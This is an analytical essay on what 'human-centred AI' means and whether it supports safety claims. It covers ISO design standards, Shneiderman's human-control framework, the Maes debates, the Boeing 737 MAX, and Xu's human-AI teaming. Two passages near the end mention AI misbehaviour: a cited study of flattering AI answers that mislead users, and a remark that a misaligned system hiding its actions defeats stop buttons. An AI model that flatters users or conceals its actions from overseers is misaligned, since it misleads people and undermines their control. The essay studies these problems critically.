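# What "human-centred AI" means to HCI researchers, university institutes and companies, and which meaning makes a claim about safety

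## What "human-centred AI" can mean, and what counts as a safety claim

Researchers, university institutes, regulators and companies use "human-centred AI" to mean artificial intelligence that they regard as serving people, or their own way of building it. The phrase is most closely associated with human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design computers that people can use. Those who adopt it tend to worry that engineers build AI systems to score well on accuracy or speed and think about the people affected only afterwards. They disagree about the remedy. Some want software that never acts without a person directing it. Others accept software that acts alone if people benefit, and still others use the phrase for a way of running a design project. Some of them also claim that human-centred AI is safer, and whether they are right depends largely on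 which of these meanings they intend.

### Designing around users

The most settled idea in the area is human-centred design, a process that starts from users' needs and tests designs with users, whatever the product is. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a standard for it, ISO 9241-210, as part of *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019). ISO reviewed the standard in 2025 and left it unchanged. It applies to hardware and software, and ISO's examples include process control systems, mobile phones and vending machines. A short online summary, driftsys' *ISO-9241-210*, lists four activities: understand the context of use, specify what users require, produce a design, and evaluate the design against the requirements.

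Designers of a railway station ticket machine, for example, first watch the people who use it, including tourists, commuters with two minutes to spare, and people who have left their glasses at home. They use what they see to write requirements, such as that a first-time visitor can buy a single fare in under a minute. They then build a mock-up, time strangers using it, and revise and retest it until the times come down.

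The standard includes a checklist that a firm can use to support a claim of conformance, which is a claim about how the firm ran its project. ISO notes that the document does not cover health or safety in detail. None of the four activities depends on what the machine is for, so a slot machine maker could follow them all and produce a machine that people find very easy to use.

### Automation, autonomy, control, augmentation

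Four other terms come up all the time, and the weekly grocery shop is enough to explain them.

Automation means that a machine does all or part of a task. A standing grocery order that sends the same basket every Thursday is automation, because the shop's computer places the order without choosing anything. Autonomy means that a system chooses its own actions without a person approving each one. A grocery service is autonomous if it predicts what a household will eat, picks the shop, replaces a brand that has run out, and pays. Human control is a person's ability to direct, foresee, stop and reverse what a system does. A customer has control to the extent that she can set a budget, see the basket before the shop charges her, cancel the order and return items. Augmentation means using AI to help a person do a task instead of doing it for them. For example, an app might compare prices and warn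 the customer that the milk will run out on Friday, while she writes the list and does the buying.

A system's autonomy and a person's control over it can vary independently. A standing order has almost no autonomy, yet the customer has little control over it if the shop makes cancelling difficult. A service that chooses everything for her might give her two hours to cancel with one tap, and she would then have more control over it than over the standing order. Ben Shneiderman, an influential HCI researcher, put human control and computer automation on two separate axes for this reason. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) restates his framework with "AI autonomy" on the second axis, although controlling a standing order is very different from controlling a service that shops on its own initiative.

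### Where the phrase came from

The term "human-centred" came into debates about computers through factories and trade unions. In the 1970s, British aerospace workers drew up the Lucas Plan, a proposal for their company to use its skills to make socially useful products. Meanwhile, Scandinavian researchers were developing ways for workers to help design their own tools, and West Germany had a programme to humanise work. In the 1980s, a European Commission programme on "anthropocentric" production systems brought these ideas together.

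Mike Cooley, an engineer and trade unionist, was the best-known voice of the movement. In *Human Centred Systems*, Cooley (1987) complained that engineers accept a system as scientific only if it is predictable, repeatable and mathematically measurable, and that these demands tend to shut out human judgement and intuition. He was also founding chairman of the board of the journal *AI & Society*, and Gill (2016), in *Architect or Bee?*, places him at the head of a "human-centred intellectual tradition". Cooley's concern was with skilled workers, and whether they would keep their skills as machines were introduced.

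Later writers trace the idea to other origins. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, traces it to the personal computer boom of the 1980s, when designers reacted against machines that only experts could operate. Pyae (2025), in *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?*, starts with J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart, who wrote in the early 1960s about computers that would extend human abilities. So the phrase has at least three histories, concerned with power at work, ease of use and augmentation, and people who mean quite different things by it can each point to a respectable one.

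The full phrase "human-centred AI" appeared in an encyclopedia article as early as 1999, according to *Defining Human-Centered AI* (Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou, 2023). It reached a wide public in March 2018, when Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote in the *New York Times* about how to make AI that is good for people. Li wanted automation to build on human strengths such as dexterity and adaptability, with machines monitoring mundane tasks and guarding against error, fatigue and distraction. Stanford opened its Institute for Human-Centered AI in 2019, with Li as co-director. An expert group of the European Commission called for "human-centric" AI the same year, and Shneiderman took up the term "human-centred AI" in 2020. By July 2022, a search for the phrase in Scopus, a large database of scientific literature, returned 215 records.

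### What the literature reviews found

Most papers that use the phrase do not define it. Schmager and colleagues, who ran that Scopus search, kept 109 papers after reading the abstracts and then the full texts, and found that about two in three offered no definition. They compiled a table of nine definitions from the rest. Capel and Brereton (2023) mapped peer-reviewed research that mentions "human-centered artificial intelligence", "human-centered machine learning" or a variant, covering over 250 studies by Xu's account. They too reported considerable ambiguity about what it means to design or evaluate such AI. Their map has some established clusters and two emerging ones, interaction with AI and ethical AI. Both teams began from a keyword, so they measured how widely the label has spread rather than the content of a shared programme.

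The label covers aims that pull against each other. Wilkens, Cost Reyes and colleagues (2021), in *Understandings and perspectives of human-centered AI*, looked at 133 publications in English and German and kept 85 that had something to do with AI at work. Four of them read and coded the texts without fixing categories beforehand, and they came out with five perspectives:

- People tire and lose concentration, and AI should make up for it. The example is a sensor system that assists a train or truck driver.
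- The AI is the weak part, and developers should make it more reliable, fair and explainable, for instance by having doctors classify the data from which a diagnostic system learns.
- The worker's physical and mental integrity comes first. A robot takes over the tasks that wear people down, and the worker decides which ones.
- People and AI together can do what neither does alone, as in medical diagnosis, and the measure of success is how far human ability grows.
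- AI must stay under the worker's control, and labour regulations and agreements between employers and works councils should guarantee it.

Wilkens and colleagues concluded that the first, third and fourth of these cannot be fully reconciled, because they assume contradictory things about human nature. A clash with the fifth is also easy to imagine. The scheme includes driver assistance in which the AI always steers and assistance that starts only when the driver asks. The version that always steers could rank high as compensation for a weak driver while taking away what a works council would want to protect. The five perspectives rest on one team's interpretive reading, confined to the workplace, and the team itself called for a more quantitative check.

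*What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2025) gives a shorter list of four themes, drawn from hand-picked examples (degree programmes, an IBM text, European regulators, other scholars) rather than a systematic sample. The themes are supporting human skills without displacing them or violating fundamental rights, building in values such as transparency, taking human performance as the benchmark, and studying AI systems with the methods of psychology. Guest rejects much of this and then redefines AI.

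The lists differ on three points, one of which is whether AI should resemble people. Guest's themes include human-level performance, and Xu, in a 2019 definition that appears in Schmager and colleagues' table, calls for technology that is "more like human intelligence". Wilkens and colleagues found the same idea but left it out of their five perspectives. They remarked that nobody had asked whether an AI modelled on a human being is human-centred or the opposite.

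Definitions also differ on whether human-centred AI can replace people. The HCI researcher Yvonne Rogers defines the field by systems that enhance people's capacities "rather than replacing them through automation", and Xu's 2019 definition also rules out replacement. But *Understanding Human-Centred AI*, a longer journal review in which Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou (2025) return to the subject, sorts the purposes of human-centred AI into augmentation, AI autonomy and automation. On that reading, autonomy alone does not exclude a system that does a whole job by itself.

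Control is one of two central concepts in Schmager and colleagues' 2023 synthesis. In their proposed definition, human-centred AI seeks "to augment human capabilities while maintaining human control over AI systems". But none of the nine definitions in their table contains the word "control". They took the concept from the frameworks around the definitions, mainly Shneiderman's. Control is also missing from Guest's four themes, although the IBM text that Guest quotes mentions it.

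Practitioners seem no closer to agreement. Pyae reduced 81 definitions to 26 attributes with the help of 15 experts, then had 120 AI professionals and domain experts rate each attribute from 1 to 7. "Human values" averaged highest, at 5.91. "Human control" averaged 5.38, and its ratings varied more than those of any attribute ranked above it. The exact ranking probably deserves little weight, since the top three of Pyae's four tiers all fit between 5.19 and 5.91. People who are allowed to rate everything as important mostly will, and respondents did not have to choose between control and convenience, as designers do.

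Only two of the nine definitions in the 2023 table mention safety. *Framing the Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Concepts and Methods* (Maranesi and colleagues, 2025) searched three databases for applications of human-centred AI in design and narrowed 1,035 records to 14 studies, many of them in health care. Three of the 14 used human-centred design methods and two named safety as a design principle. None of the studies allowed a comparison between techniques, so they cannot show whether human-centred methods produce safer systems than ordinary methods. The review describes current principles as often vague and difficult to implement.

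In *Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Hughes, Jia and Sujan (2026) collected 330 principles from 35 papers on one part of the field, AI whose workings people can understand. They chose to treat human-centredness there as a design process rather than a technique. *Making Sense of the Human in Human-Centered AI* (2025) critically reads prominent texts, finds that they reflect little on what "human" means, and criticises them for leaving out people's political life. In 2026, Rogers, Churchill and colleagues were still debating the impact of human-centred AI in *Human-Centred AI or AI-Enabled HCI?*, a panel for their own field. In a foundational handbook chapter, Xu reports that researchers have not agreed whether AI should be a tool or a teammate.

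### Three things that "centred" can describe

Much of this confusion arises because "centred" can describe how people design a system, what the system is for, or who controls it while it runs. ISO 9241-210 is wholly about design. The European expert group's wording, which commits AI to "the service of humanity and the common good", is about purpose. The works-council agreements in Wilkens and colleagues' fifth perspective are about control during use.

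A system can pass on one count and fail on the others, as three imaginary grocery services show. The first is an online supermarket that tests its app with hundreds of shoppers and fixes every point where they hesitate. Its managers want larger orders, so they have the app add items by default and make the cancel button hard to find. The design process followed standard practice, but the service doesn't serve the customer's interests, and she has little control over it.

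Suppose a charity uses an algorithm to send food parcels to housebound people. The purpose is good, but nobody asked the recipients what they can eat or whether they can open the tins, and they cannot change or stop a delivery.

A system can also give its user full control without being human-centred in other ways. A man writes a script that buys baby formula as soon as it is in stock, to resell at three times the price. The script does exactly what he tells it to, and he can watch each purchase, stop it with a keystroke and return the tins. But he has never tested it with another user, and it leaves parents facing empty shelves. Human control is always control by a particular person, who may be the source of the harm.

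Each sense also needs its own kind of evidence. To check the design process, an inspector asks for the records of the user tests. Checking the purpose takes more investigation, because the inspector has to find out who gains from the system, who loses, and what its owners reward. To check control, the inspector can try to stop the system while it is running. A good result on one of these checks does not replace the other two.

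### Four questions for a safety claim

A statement that human-centred AI is safe or safer is a safety claim if it specifies which systems are covered, which harms they reduce, what they are safer than, and what observation would count against the statement.

Suppose a company announces, "We build AI that keeps people at the centre." This could refer to everything the company makes or only to the product on the same web page. It doesn't specify a harm, so a reader could equally take it to be about job losses, bad medical advice or data theft. It also doesn't compare the AI with the company's older products, a competitor's products or doing the job by hand. Even an injury to a customer wouldn't contradict the statement, because the company could sincerely reply that people were at the centre all along and that it will learn from the accident.

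One of the nine definitions that Schmager and colleagues collected, from the computer scientist Andreas Holzinger, describes human-centred AI as an approach that aligns AI with human values, ethical principles and legal requirements "to ensure safety and security". This is fine as a statement of Holzinger's aim, but not as a finding. If safety is part of the definition, an unsafe system does not count as human-centred, so "human-centred AI is safe" is true however many accidents there are. A usable safety claim has to identify the systems it covers by a feature that an observer can check before knowing how safe they are, such as an approval step or a stop button.

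Suppose the grocery service that shops on its own initiative publishes this: "For orders above £50, we now wait until the customer has seen the basket and approved it. Customers with this approval step will pay for fewer items they did not want than customers of the same service without it." The claim covers only the systems that handle this company's orders above £50. The harm is money spent on unwanted goods, not leaked addresses or spoiled food. The comparison is the same service without the approval step. To test the claim, the company assigns customers at random to one version or the other and counts the unwanted items they pay for over six months. The claim fails if customers with the approval step pay for as many as the others.

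It might well fail. Customers who see the same request every Thursday could learn to tap "approve" without reading the basket.

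## Ben Shneiderman's programme of supertools under human control

Ben Shneiderman, who founded the Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory at the University of Maryland in 1983, makes the best-known version of the claim that human control makes AI safer. He wants machines to do much of the work while people stay in charge of them, and he calls such machines supertools. He argued for much of this in 1997, when he debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab at two conferences, long before he called it human-centred AI.

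### The debates with Pattie Maes

Maes argued for software agents, programs that learn a user's habits and act on the user's behalf without waiting for instructions. In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), she described several that her laboratory had built, including agents that traded second-hand goods in a marketplace called Kasbah. A student selling a U2 album could tell an agent to ask $12, accept no less than $9 and keep trying for two months, and it would haggle with other people's agents for her. Maes thought people would have to delegate like this because the web was too big and disorderly to lay out on a screen and most new users had no training. She didn't mind giving up some control, and said that even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she would leave the repairs to someone else.

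Shneiderman spoke in favour of direct manipulation, a term he coined in 1982 for software in which users act on objects they can see, get an immediate response and can undo their actions. He showed the audience 4,700 cases from a juvenile justice department, plotted as dots by the offender's age and the number of days before officials decided on a treatment plan. Some of the dots formed unexpected lines. He and his colleagues suspected a bug, but when they clicked on the dots they found a batch of drug arrests from one county on one day. He argued that it would be hard to program an agent to look for patterns that nobody had anticipated.

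Shneiderman worried mainly that talking about intelligent, autonomous agents would lead people to hold the computer responsible when something goes wrong, and forget the programmer or the operator. Maes agreed that users should answer for their agents, but she didn't see why the problem was specific to agents.

Elsewhere, both made concessions. Shneiderman accepted software that adapts "below the table", as an engine controller does under the bonnet, provided the driver can still predict what the car will do. Maes accepted that users must be able to understand an agent and bypass it.

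Someone in the audience asked about cockpits and medical systems, where users make mistakes too. Maes answered that she had stuck to tasks where an error does little harm, because it would be very hard to build agents that always do the right thing. Shneiderman answered that people in an emergency can't solve problems and can only do what they have rehearsed. He added that they are likely to switch off an automatic system if they are unsure what it will do, even when it could have helped them. Both answers seem sensible, but neither covers a dangerous task that is too fast for any person to do.

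Maes also suggested that Shneiderman's own autofocus camera was a sort of agent. A colleague was using it to photograph the debate, and almost all the pictures were unusable because the camera had focused on a poster in the background. Shneiderman took this as a warning about agents and divided the blame among himself, the photographer and the manufacturer. By 2020 the automatic camera had become one of his favourite examples of a tool under human control.

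### Dropping the trade-off

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, set out to overturn the idea that a designer who wants more automation has to accept less human control. Engineers had used this idea for four decades. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank listed ten levels of automation along a single line. A person does the whole job at the lowest level. About halfway up, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if she approves. One level higher, it goes ahead unless she vetoes the action in time, and at the top it makes every decision regardless of her input. The Society of Automotive Engineers later published a similar scale for cars, with six levels that run from a driver who does everything to a car that can drive itself in every situation a human can.

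Critics had already complained about the list. Shneiderman quotes Sheridan's own remark in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than anyone expected. He also quotes an American military advisory board that found the levels unproductive as a plan for development, and admits that his own publications had repeated the one-dimensional picture.

Shneiderman argues that automation and human control can vary independently, so a chart of them needs two axes, with human control on the vertical axis and computer automation on the horizontal. Some familiar products already have high levels of both. A phone camera sets the aperture, finds the focus and compensates for shaking hands, while its owner frames the picture, taps the screen to correct the focus and adjusts the brightness afterwards. A designer who believes that more automation must mean less control will therefore overlook good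 designs. Shneiderman concludes that designers should usually aim for the top right of the chart, where their designs are more likely to be "Trusted, Reliable & Safe". Thirteen days later, in the second draft of *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he changed this to "Reliable, Safe & Trustworthy", since people may trust a system that doesn't deserve it. In an interview published by The Next Web (2022), he called the supposed trade-off a misguided "zero-sum game".

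The camera shows that a highly automated device can leave its user in control. But Shneiderman gets this result partly by measuring something different from what Sheridan and Verplank measured. His horizontal axis is meant to show how much of the work the machine does, though he sometimes labels it "automation/autonomy", as if the two were the same. Sheridan and Verplank's levels mostly describe who decides. If, by definition, the machine at the top level acts regardless of the person's wishes, no interface can give that person control there.

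A phone camera takes no picture until somebody presses the button, whereas a Kasbah agent chooses its own offers. An owner selling a $12 album can set limits beforehand, and perhaps call off the sale or get the album back afterwards, but she doesn't approve each move. That is plenty of control for such a small sale, but it would be far too little if she were selling her house, or if the software could finish the deal before she had read the first offer. So the old trade-off between automation and human control comes back whenever a machine has to choose quickly or can't undo what it has done, and Shneiderman's chart has a place for such machines.

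### Four quadrants and two danger zones

The bottom left quadrant, with little automation and little control, holds simple devices such as clocks, mousetraps and land mines. Shneiderman uses the top left quadrant for activities that people want to do for themselves, such as riding a bicycle, playing the piano or baking.

The bottom-right quadrant of Shneiderman's framework has high automation and low human control. Some of its tasks are so predictable that nobody needs to supervise them, such as changing gear in an automatic car. Others leave no time for a person to step in, and his examples are airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. Since a failure could kill someone, he asks for extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring during use.

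The top-right quadrant, where human control and computer automation are both high, is for complex and poorly understood tasks in changing conditions. Shneiderman calls it the goal "often, but not always". A task can also move out of this quadrant. For example, once engineers had standardised lift shafts, they could automate more of the job.

Shneiderman's programme permits a good deal of autonomy. He has no objection to a pacemaker that regulates a sleeping patient's heartbeat, and he expects that well-proven designs may need less human supervision over time. But he opposes making autonomy the default goal, particularly for tasks that engineers do not yet understand well.

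He shades two danger zones along the edges of the chart. The one at the far right is excessive automation, where he places the flight software of the Boeing 737 MAX. The one at the top is excessive human control, which lets people make deadly mistakes. His remedy for excessive human control is an interlock, a mechanism that blocks an action under certain conditions. A breathalyser can stop a drunk driver from starting the car. A jet's reverse thrusters engage only once a gauge in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground, and a self-cleaning oven keeps its door locked above 600°F.

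Each of these interlocks makes people safer by taking some control away from them, so Shneiderman is not claiming that more human control is safer. He also moves control from one person to another. In the future he sketches for cars, drivers would do less and regional centres would manage the traffic, changing speeds for thousands of vehicles at once. When a driver wants to go faster than the centre allows, it may be unclear which human is in control.

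His treatment of weapons is harder to follow. Both drafts of the 2020 paper list defensive weapons in the bottom right quadrant, next to airbags, as systems that leave no time for human control. But they also list the Patriot, a defensive missile system, as a disaster of excessive autonomy because it shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq War. In *Human-Centered AI*, a 2021 essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*, he wrote that no weapons system should be fully autonomous, even where the case for autonomy in defence is strong.

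The two texts are compatible if "fully" is read strictly. An officer could decide when to switch on a missile battery and which area it covers, and leave the individual shots to the computer. Shneiderman may have had this in mind, but he doesn't explain it in either text, and readers can't tell from the chart whether he would allow a particular weapon.

### Pain relief in four versions

Shneiderman's most detailed example is pain relief for people who have had surgery, have severe cancer or are in a hospice. He gives one design for each quadrant.

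The simplest device, at the bottom left, is a morphine drip that delivers a fixed amount at regular intervals. The patient can't change the dose and the device doesn't adjust it. The machine at the bottom right varies the dose according to the time of day, the patient's activity and readings from sensors on her body. Its weakness is that the sensors can't measure how much pain she feels.

At the top left, the patient controls how much medicine she gets and how often by squeezing a trigger when she is in pain. She could easily overdose, so the device needs interlocks. After each dose, the trigger stops working for a lockout period, typically 6 to 10 minutes, and a second limit caps the total dose over 1 to 4 hours. With a 10-minute lockout, she can get at most about six doses an hour, and the cap may stop her sooner.

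The top right version, which Shneiderman favours, keeps the trigger but uses sensors and machine learning to set a dose that suits the patient and her illness, while preventing an overdose. The patient can find out how the device works and why it limits her medicine. Staff in a hospital control centre monitor hundreds of these devices, deal with power cuts, review the records and collect data for the next model.

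The example gives perhaps the paper's best argument for human control. Only the patient knows how much pain they are in, and pressing the trigger passes that information to the machine. This specific reason to keep a person involved doesn't depend on any general view about people and computers.

It is less clear that the favoured design sits as high on the control axis as the simpler trigger. With the simpler trigger, the patient largely determined her own dose, within limits, whereas in the favoured design an algorithm determines it. Shneiderman could reply that the patient wants to control her pain and doesn't care about milligrams, and that a better-chosen dose gives her more control over the pain. That's a fair reply, but it makes a device's position on the axis depend on what the observer thinks the patient is trying to control. The favoured design also gives the hospital a control room,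 which the simpler device did not have.

The example also combines different kinds of safety feature. The lockout and the cap restrict the patient, the dose calculation is automation, and the control centre is a staffing and management measure. Shneiderman cites a clinical article for his view that existing patient-controlled devices are safe and effective if hospitals design and manage them well, and he mentions problems with young and old patients. He reports no trial comparing the four designs, and the fourth is a proposal.

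### Interfaces and supertools

A system in the top right quadrant should be "comprehensible, predictable, and controllable", and Shneiderman lists six interface principles that he expects to make it so. He calls them the Prometheus Principles, after the god who gave people fire:

- The interface is consistent, so that users can form, express and revise their intentions.
- Users can see the objects and actions that matter to them all the time.
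- They can act quickly and in small steps, and reverse each step.
- Every action gets informative feedback.
- Progress indicators show the current status.
- A report confirms that the job is complete.

These are recognisably the principles of direct manipulation from the 1990s, and Shneiderman finds support for them in the design guidelines of several large technology companies. His examples are mostly household ones. In a lift, the button lights up when the passenger presses it, a display shows which floor the lift has reached, and a tone sounds when it arrives. Firefighters can override the automatic system.

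Lifts are very safe because of mechanisms the passenger doesn't control. The doors open only when the lift is at a floor, and three layers of backup stop it from falling if the cables break, as Shneiderman himself points out. Good buttons get the passenger to the floor she wants, which is useful but separate from safety.

Shneiderman also cares a great deal about how people imagine computers. In a commentary later in 2020, subtitled *Three Fresh Ideas*, he asked designers to stop portraying machines as intelligent teammates and to describe them as powerful appliances and remotely operated devices. His 2022 book sets out four pairs of images. According to a 2022 *Book Review* from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), he prefers supertools to intelligent agents, remotely operated "tele-bots" to robot teammates, control centres to "assured autonomy" (autonomy whose reliability its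 developers try to guarantee), and "active appliances" to social robots.

In a set of lecture slides, Shneiderman gives examples of designs he likes. The Bloomberg Terminal, which shows financial traders many streams of data at once, is a supertool. NASA's Mars rovers and the da Vinci surgical system, which a surgeon operates from a console, are tele-bots. The active appliances include dishwashers and rice cookers, but also the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner that finds its own way around a room, and the implanted pacemaker, which the patient does not operate. So an appliance doesn't need somebody to steer it. It seems to qualify because it does a limited job and nobody is tempted to treat it as a person.

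In the 2021 essay, Shneiderman applies this preference to older people who need help clearing the table after dinner. Conventional AI researchers might build a robot to carry the plates to the kitchen, which he thinks would erode their agency. He suggests a small dishwasher in or beside the table, so that people can slide the plates in themselves. He also praises Meals on Wheels, because its volunteers bring company as well as food. The dishwasher is an attractive idea for someone who can still lift a plate, but someone with advanced arthritis might well feel that the robot gave her more control over her evening.

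### The Boeing 737 MAX

Shneiderman returns to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, more than to any other failure. Both involved MCAS, flight software that pushed the aircraft's nose down without any instruction from the pilots when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. Because MCAS relied on one sensor, a single false reading could make it push the nose down in normal flight.

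According to Shneiderman, the designers believed that their autonomous system could not fail, so they left it out of the manual, and pilots received no training in how to switch to manual override. He presents the case as one of excessive automation, and in the 2021 essay as a consequence of putting autonomy first. This diagnosis depends on his claim about what the designers believed, but he gives no source for it, and a manufacturer might have other reasons to keep quiet about a new system, such as saving airlines the cost of retraining their crews.

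Autonomy contributed to the crashes, because software that waited for a pilot's approval would not have flown these aircraft into the ground. But anti-lock brakes also act without approval, and Shneiderman accepts those. MCAS did one narrow job, much less than an ordinary autopilot does, so it is odd to put it at the extreme end of an automation scale. By Shneiderman's own description, it belongs in the bottom right quadrant with airbags, where he demands careful design and extensive testing. MCAS did not meet that standard, because it relied on a single sensor with no backup.

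One way to separate the causes is to imagine two repairs. If the designers had kept MCAS secret but given it a second sensor, and made it shut off whenever the two disagreed, one faulty sensor could no longer have triggered it. MCAS would have been just as autonomous, and the pilots would have had no more control than before. If the designers had instead kept the single sensor but told every pilot about the software and drilled them in switching it off, the level of automation would again have been unchanged, but the pilots would have had much more control and might have saved the aircraft.

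The first repair is ordinary engineering, and the second is what Shneiderman recommends. Either might have prevented the crashes, though the second requires the crew to work out quickly what is wrong, and he was right in 1997 that people in an emergency fall back on what they have rehearsed. The case is good evidence that a cut-off switch gives pilots very little control if they don't know what they may need to cut off, but weak evidence that the aircraft had too much automation.

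### Chatbots and AI agents in 2026

Shneiderman has kept to his 1997 position even as software agents have become a large industry. In March 2026 he gave a keynote called *Supertools for Taking Control of Search* at a conference on how people search for information. In the abstract, published in the conference programme (CHIIR, 2026), he calls generative AI "startlingly impressive, but alarmingly flawed". He described the talk a week later in *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI* (2026), a message to his mailing list. A forwarded copy is on a third party's website.

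Shneiderman proposed that users begin with a request in ordinary language and then refine it with control panels of buttons, sliders, menus and check boxes. He was arguing against the belief that people will get what they need by conversing with a chatbot, and that agents will break large tasks into smaller ones for them. His reason for the panels is an old finding in interface design, that people recognise an option more easily than they recall it. ChatGPT, he said, has 25 built-in styles, but most users have never heard of them and so never ask for one. AI would still set the defaults and make recommendations. The panel would also remove any suggestion of a human-like agent, which he thinks would make users clearer about their responsibility for the results.

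Before the conference, Shneiderman had written to Chirag Shah, an information-seeking researcher who had himself criticised the phrase "human-AI collaboration". Shneiderman wrote that people have goals and intentions, while AI or any other computing machine "is just a tool (or a supertool)". He blamed the word "agent" for many of the misconceptions Shah had described.

Shah agreed with Shneiderman about what AI is, but objected that calling it "just a tool" may understate what is at stake. He argued that AI systems, unlike a hammer, change what users believe they know, take away their motivation to learn, and blur who deserves credit or blame for an idea. In his view, this happens because companies deploy the systems as if they had agency, even though they have none. He thought the word "supertool" captured this well and wished he had used it.

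Shah's objection is stronger than the polite exchange suggests. Shneiderman wants users to remain responsible, which requires them to judge the results themselves. If the tool also affects their judgement, they can have full control of it and still be misled. In the same message, Shneiderman passed on a finding by Myra Cheng and colleagues in *Science* that lends the objection some support. People who received flattering answers from an AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or repair a relationship, and they rated those answers as higher in quality. A slider for tone might help users who suspected flattery, but it would not help users who were enjoying it.

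Shah suggested settling the matter with a competition to build a useful search interface that is measurably better for learning than a blank prompt window. That would be a real test of the control panel, which Shneiderman supports with examples from hotel, airline and restaurant booking sites.

Booking a table is an easy job for a control panel because the options are few and the designer knows them in advance. Ryen White, whose work on search agents Shneiderman had criticised in the talk, wrote to him afterwards about AI that can handle long-running, complex tasks. If an agent works for hours and takes hundreds of steps, sliders at the start shape only the request, and the agent chooses the steps. Shneiderman's other proposals, such as visible progress, reversible actions and activity logs, seem more useful here, but somebody still has to watch the progress and notice a wrong step in time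 to undo it. UIST's *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents* (2026) announces a new keynote debate between Shneiderman and Maes for 4 November.

### The four questions

Shneiderman claims that his approach is safer. On an overview page for his book *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he writes that it "could lead to a safer, more understandable, and more manageable future" and will make out-of-control technologies less likely.

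The claim covers systems with high human control and high automation, but nobody can yet say exactly which systems those are. In the 2020 paper, Shneiderman calls for future research to develop "objective measures of the levels of control and autonomy". Until such measures exist, two careful inspectors could reasonably disagree about where the pain-relief device belongs.

The harms Shneiderman discusses include plane crashes, overdoses, market crashes that wipe out billions in minutes, and the manipulation of voters through social media. Most of them come from malfunctioning machines, human error or people with bad intentions. He says much less about misalignment, in which a capable system pursues something its developers and users did not intend. A stop button is of limited use if the system hides what it is doing. In July 2026 Shneiderman introduced a keynote by the AI researcher Yoshua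 Bengio on systems that are safe by design, and wrote a sympathetic account of it for HCI International's *Successful conclusion of HCII 2026* (2026). He described Bengio's plan to base safety on an AI's honesty, but did not say how supertools fit in. He also doubted that profit-driven leaders would share the benefits of AI fairly.

Shneiderman usually compares his supertools with systems that do the same job with more autonomy and less human control. But he accepts that an airbag should have no human control, so his claim can't apply to every system. It makes most sense for complex, unfamiliar tasks where a person has time to think and has knowledge the machine lacks. Limited to those tasks, the claim is narrower and more plausible than the slogan about high control and high automation.

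The last question, about what would count against the claim, is the hardest to answer. If a system with high levels of both automation and human control kills someone, Shneiderman can say that it was in one of the danger zones. He gives no threshold for "excessive", so the accident may be the only sign that there was too much automation or control.

A success would also be hard to interpret, because he does not attribute safety to the interface alone. In the second draft, a system is reliable because of sound technical practices, safe because managers build a culture of safety, and trustworthy because independent bodies oversee it. The management practices include visible commitment from leaders, invitations to staff to report problems, and reviews of failures and near misses. In the 2021 essay he adds a flight recorder for every robot, like those on aircraft. These measures are sensible,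 and most of them would make a fully autonomous system safer as well. If a well-run hospital bought his favoured device and overdoses fell, the cause might be the hospital's management rather than the device.

A fair test would hold the management constant. Researchers could randomly assign patients in the same wards, with the same staff, control room and dose limits, to a device with a trigger or to one that chooses every dose from its sensors, then count overdoses and hours of severe pain. The claim would fail if patients with the trigger did no better. Shneiderman reports no such experiment in the 2020 paper, though at the end of the 1997 debate he begged the builders of agents to "please, please, please" do their studies, with real users and real tasks.

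## Researchers who accept AI agents as partners

Wei Xu, a human factors researcher who also works on aviation, published a framework for human-centred AI in 2019, a year before Shneiderman's. Both want people to have final authority over machines, but Xu thinks an AI system can be a collaborator as well as a tool. He and his colleagues have spent several years working out how a person might share a job with an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. Shneiderman thinks it is a mistake to call such a system a teammate.

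### Xu's framework

*On some foundational aspects of human centered Artificial Intelligence* (Serafini, Barbosa and colleagues, 2021) summarises the three parts of the 2019 framework. Ethical design should make AI systems behave fairly and collaborate with people instead of competing with them. The technology should resemble human intelligence. Human factors work should make the systems comprehensible, useful and usable.

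In *Enabling Human-Centered AI*, Xu and Gao (2023) turned this into a method with 28 design principles, 15 ways of putting them into practice and seven goals. The goals are for AI to be useful, usable, trustworthy, scalable, responsible and controllable, and to augment people. Safety isn't one of them, although Xu and Gao write that AI should serve people and not harm them.

One of their 15 approaches is human-AI collaboration, in which the AI is a teammate and a person leads the team. They link this approach to usefulness and augmentation, and treat human control as a separate approach, linked to responsibility and controllability. The separation seems sensible because an AI can be an excellent teammate without anyone being in charge of it, so designers have to add human control deliberately.

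The case for treating AI agents as teammates starts from a distinction between automation and autonomy. Xu, Dainoff and colleagues (2021), in *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems*, give an aircraft autopilot as an example of automation. It follows fixed rules, and the pilots must take over when something happens that its designers didn't anticipate. An autonomous system, in their sense, has some human-like ability to learn and reason. It can sometimes handle situations its designers didn't anticipate, but its behaviour is harder to predict. They count both self-driving vehicles and smart speakers as autonomous, so a machine can meet their definition even if it mostly waits for instructions.

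In his 2026 handbook chapter, Xu models a person and an AI system as two "cognitive agents" in one joint system. Each takes in the situation, interprets it and predicts what will happen next, and either can start an action. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) adds that the two should share decisions about tasks, functions and whole systems, while people keep the final decision. Teams would therefore need a "complete and reliable mechanism" for passing authority between person and machine. This is a demanding requirement, and without such a mechanism people might be unable to use their final authority in practice.

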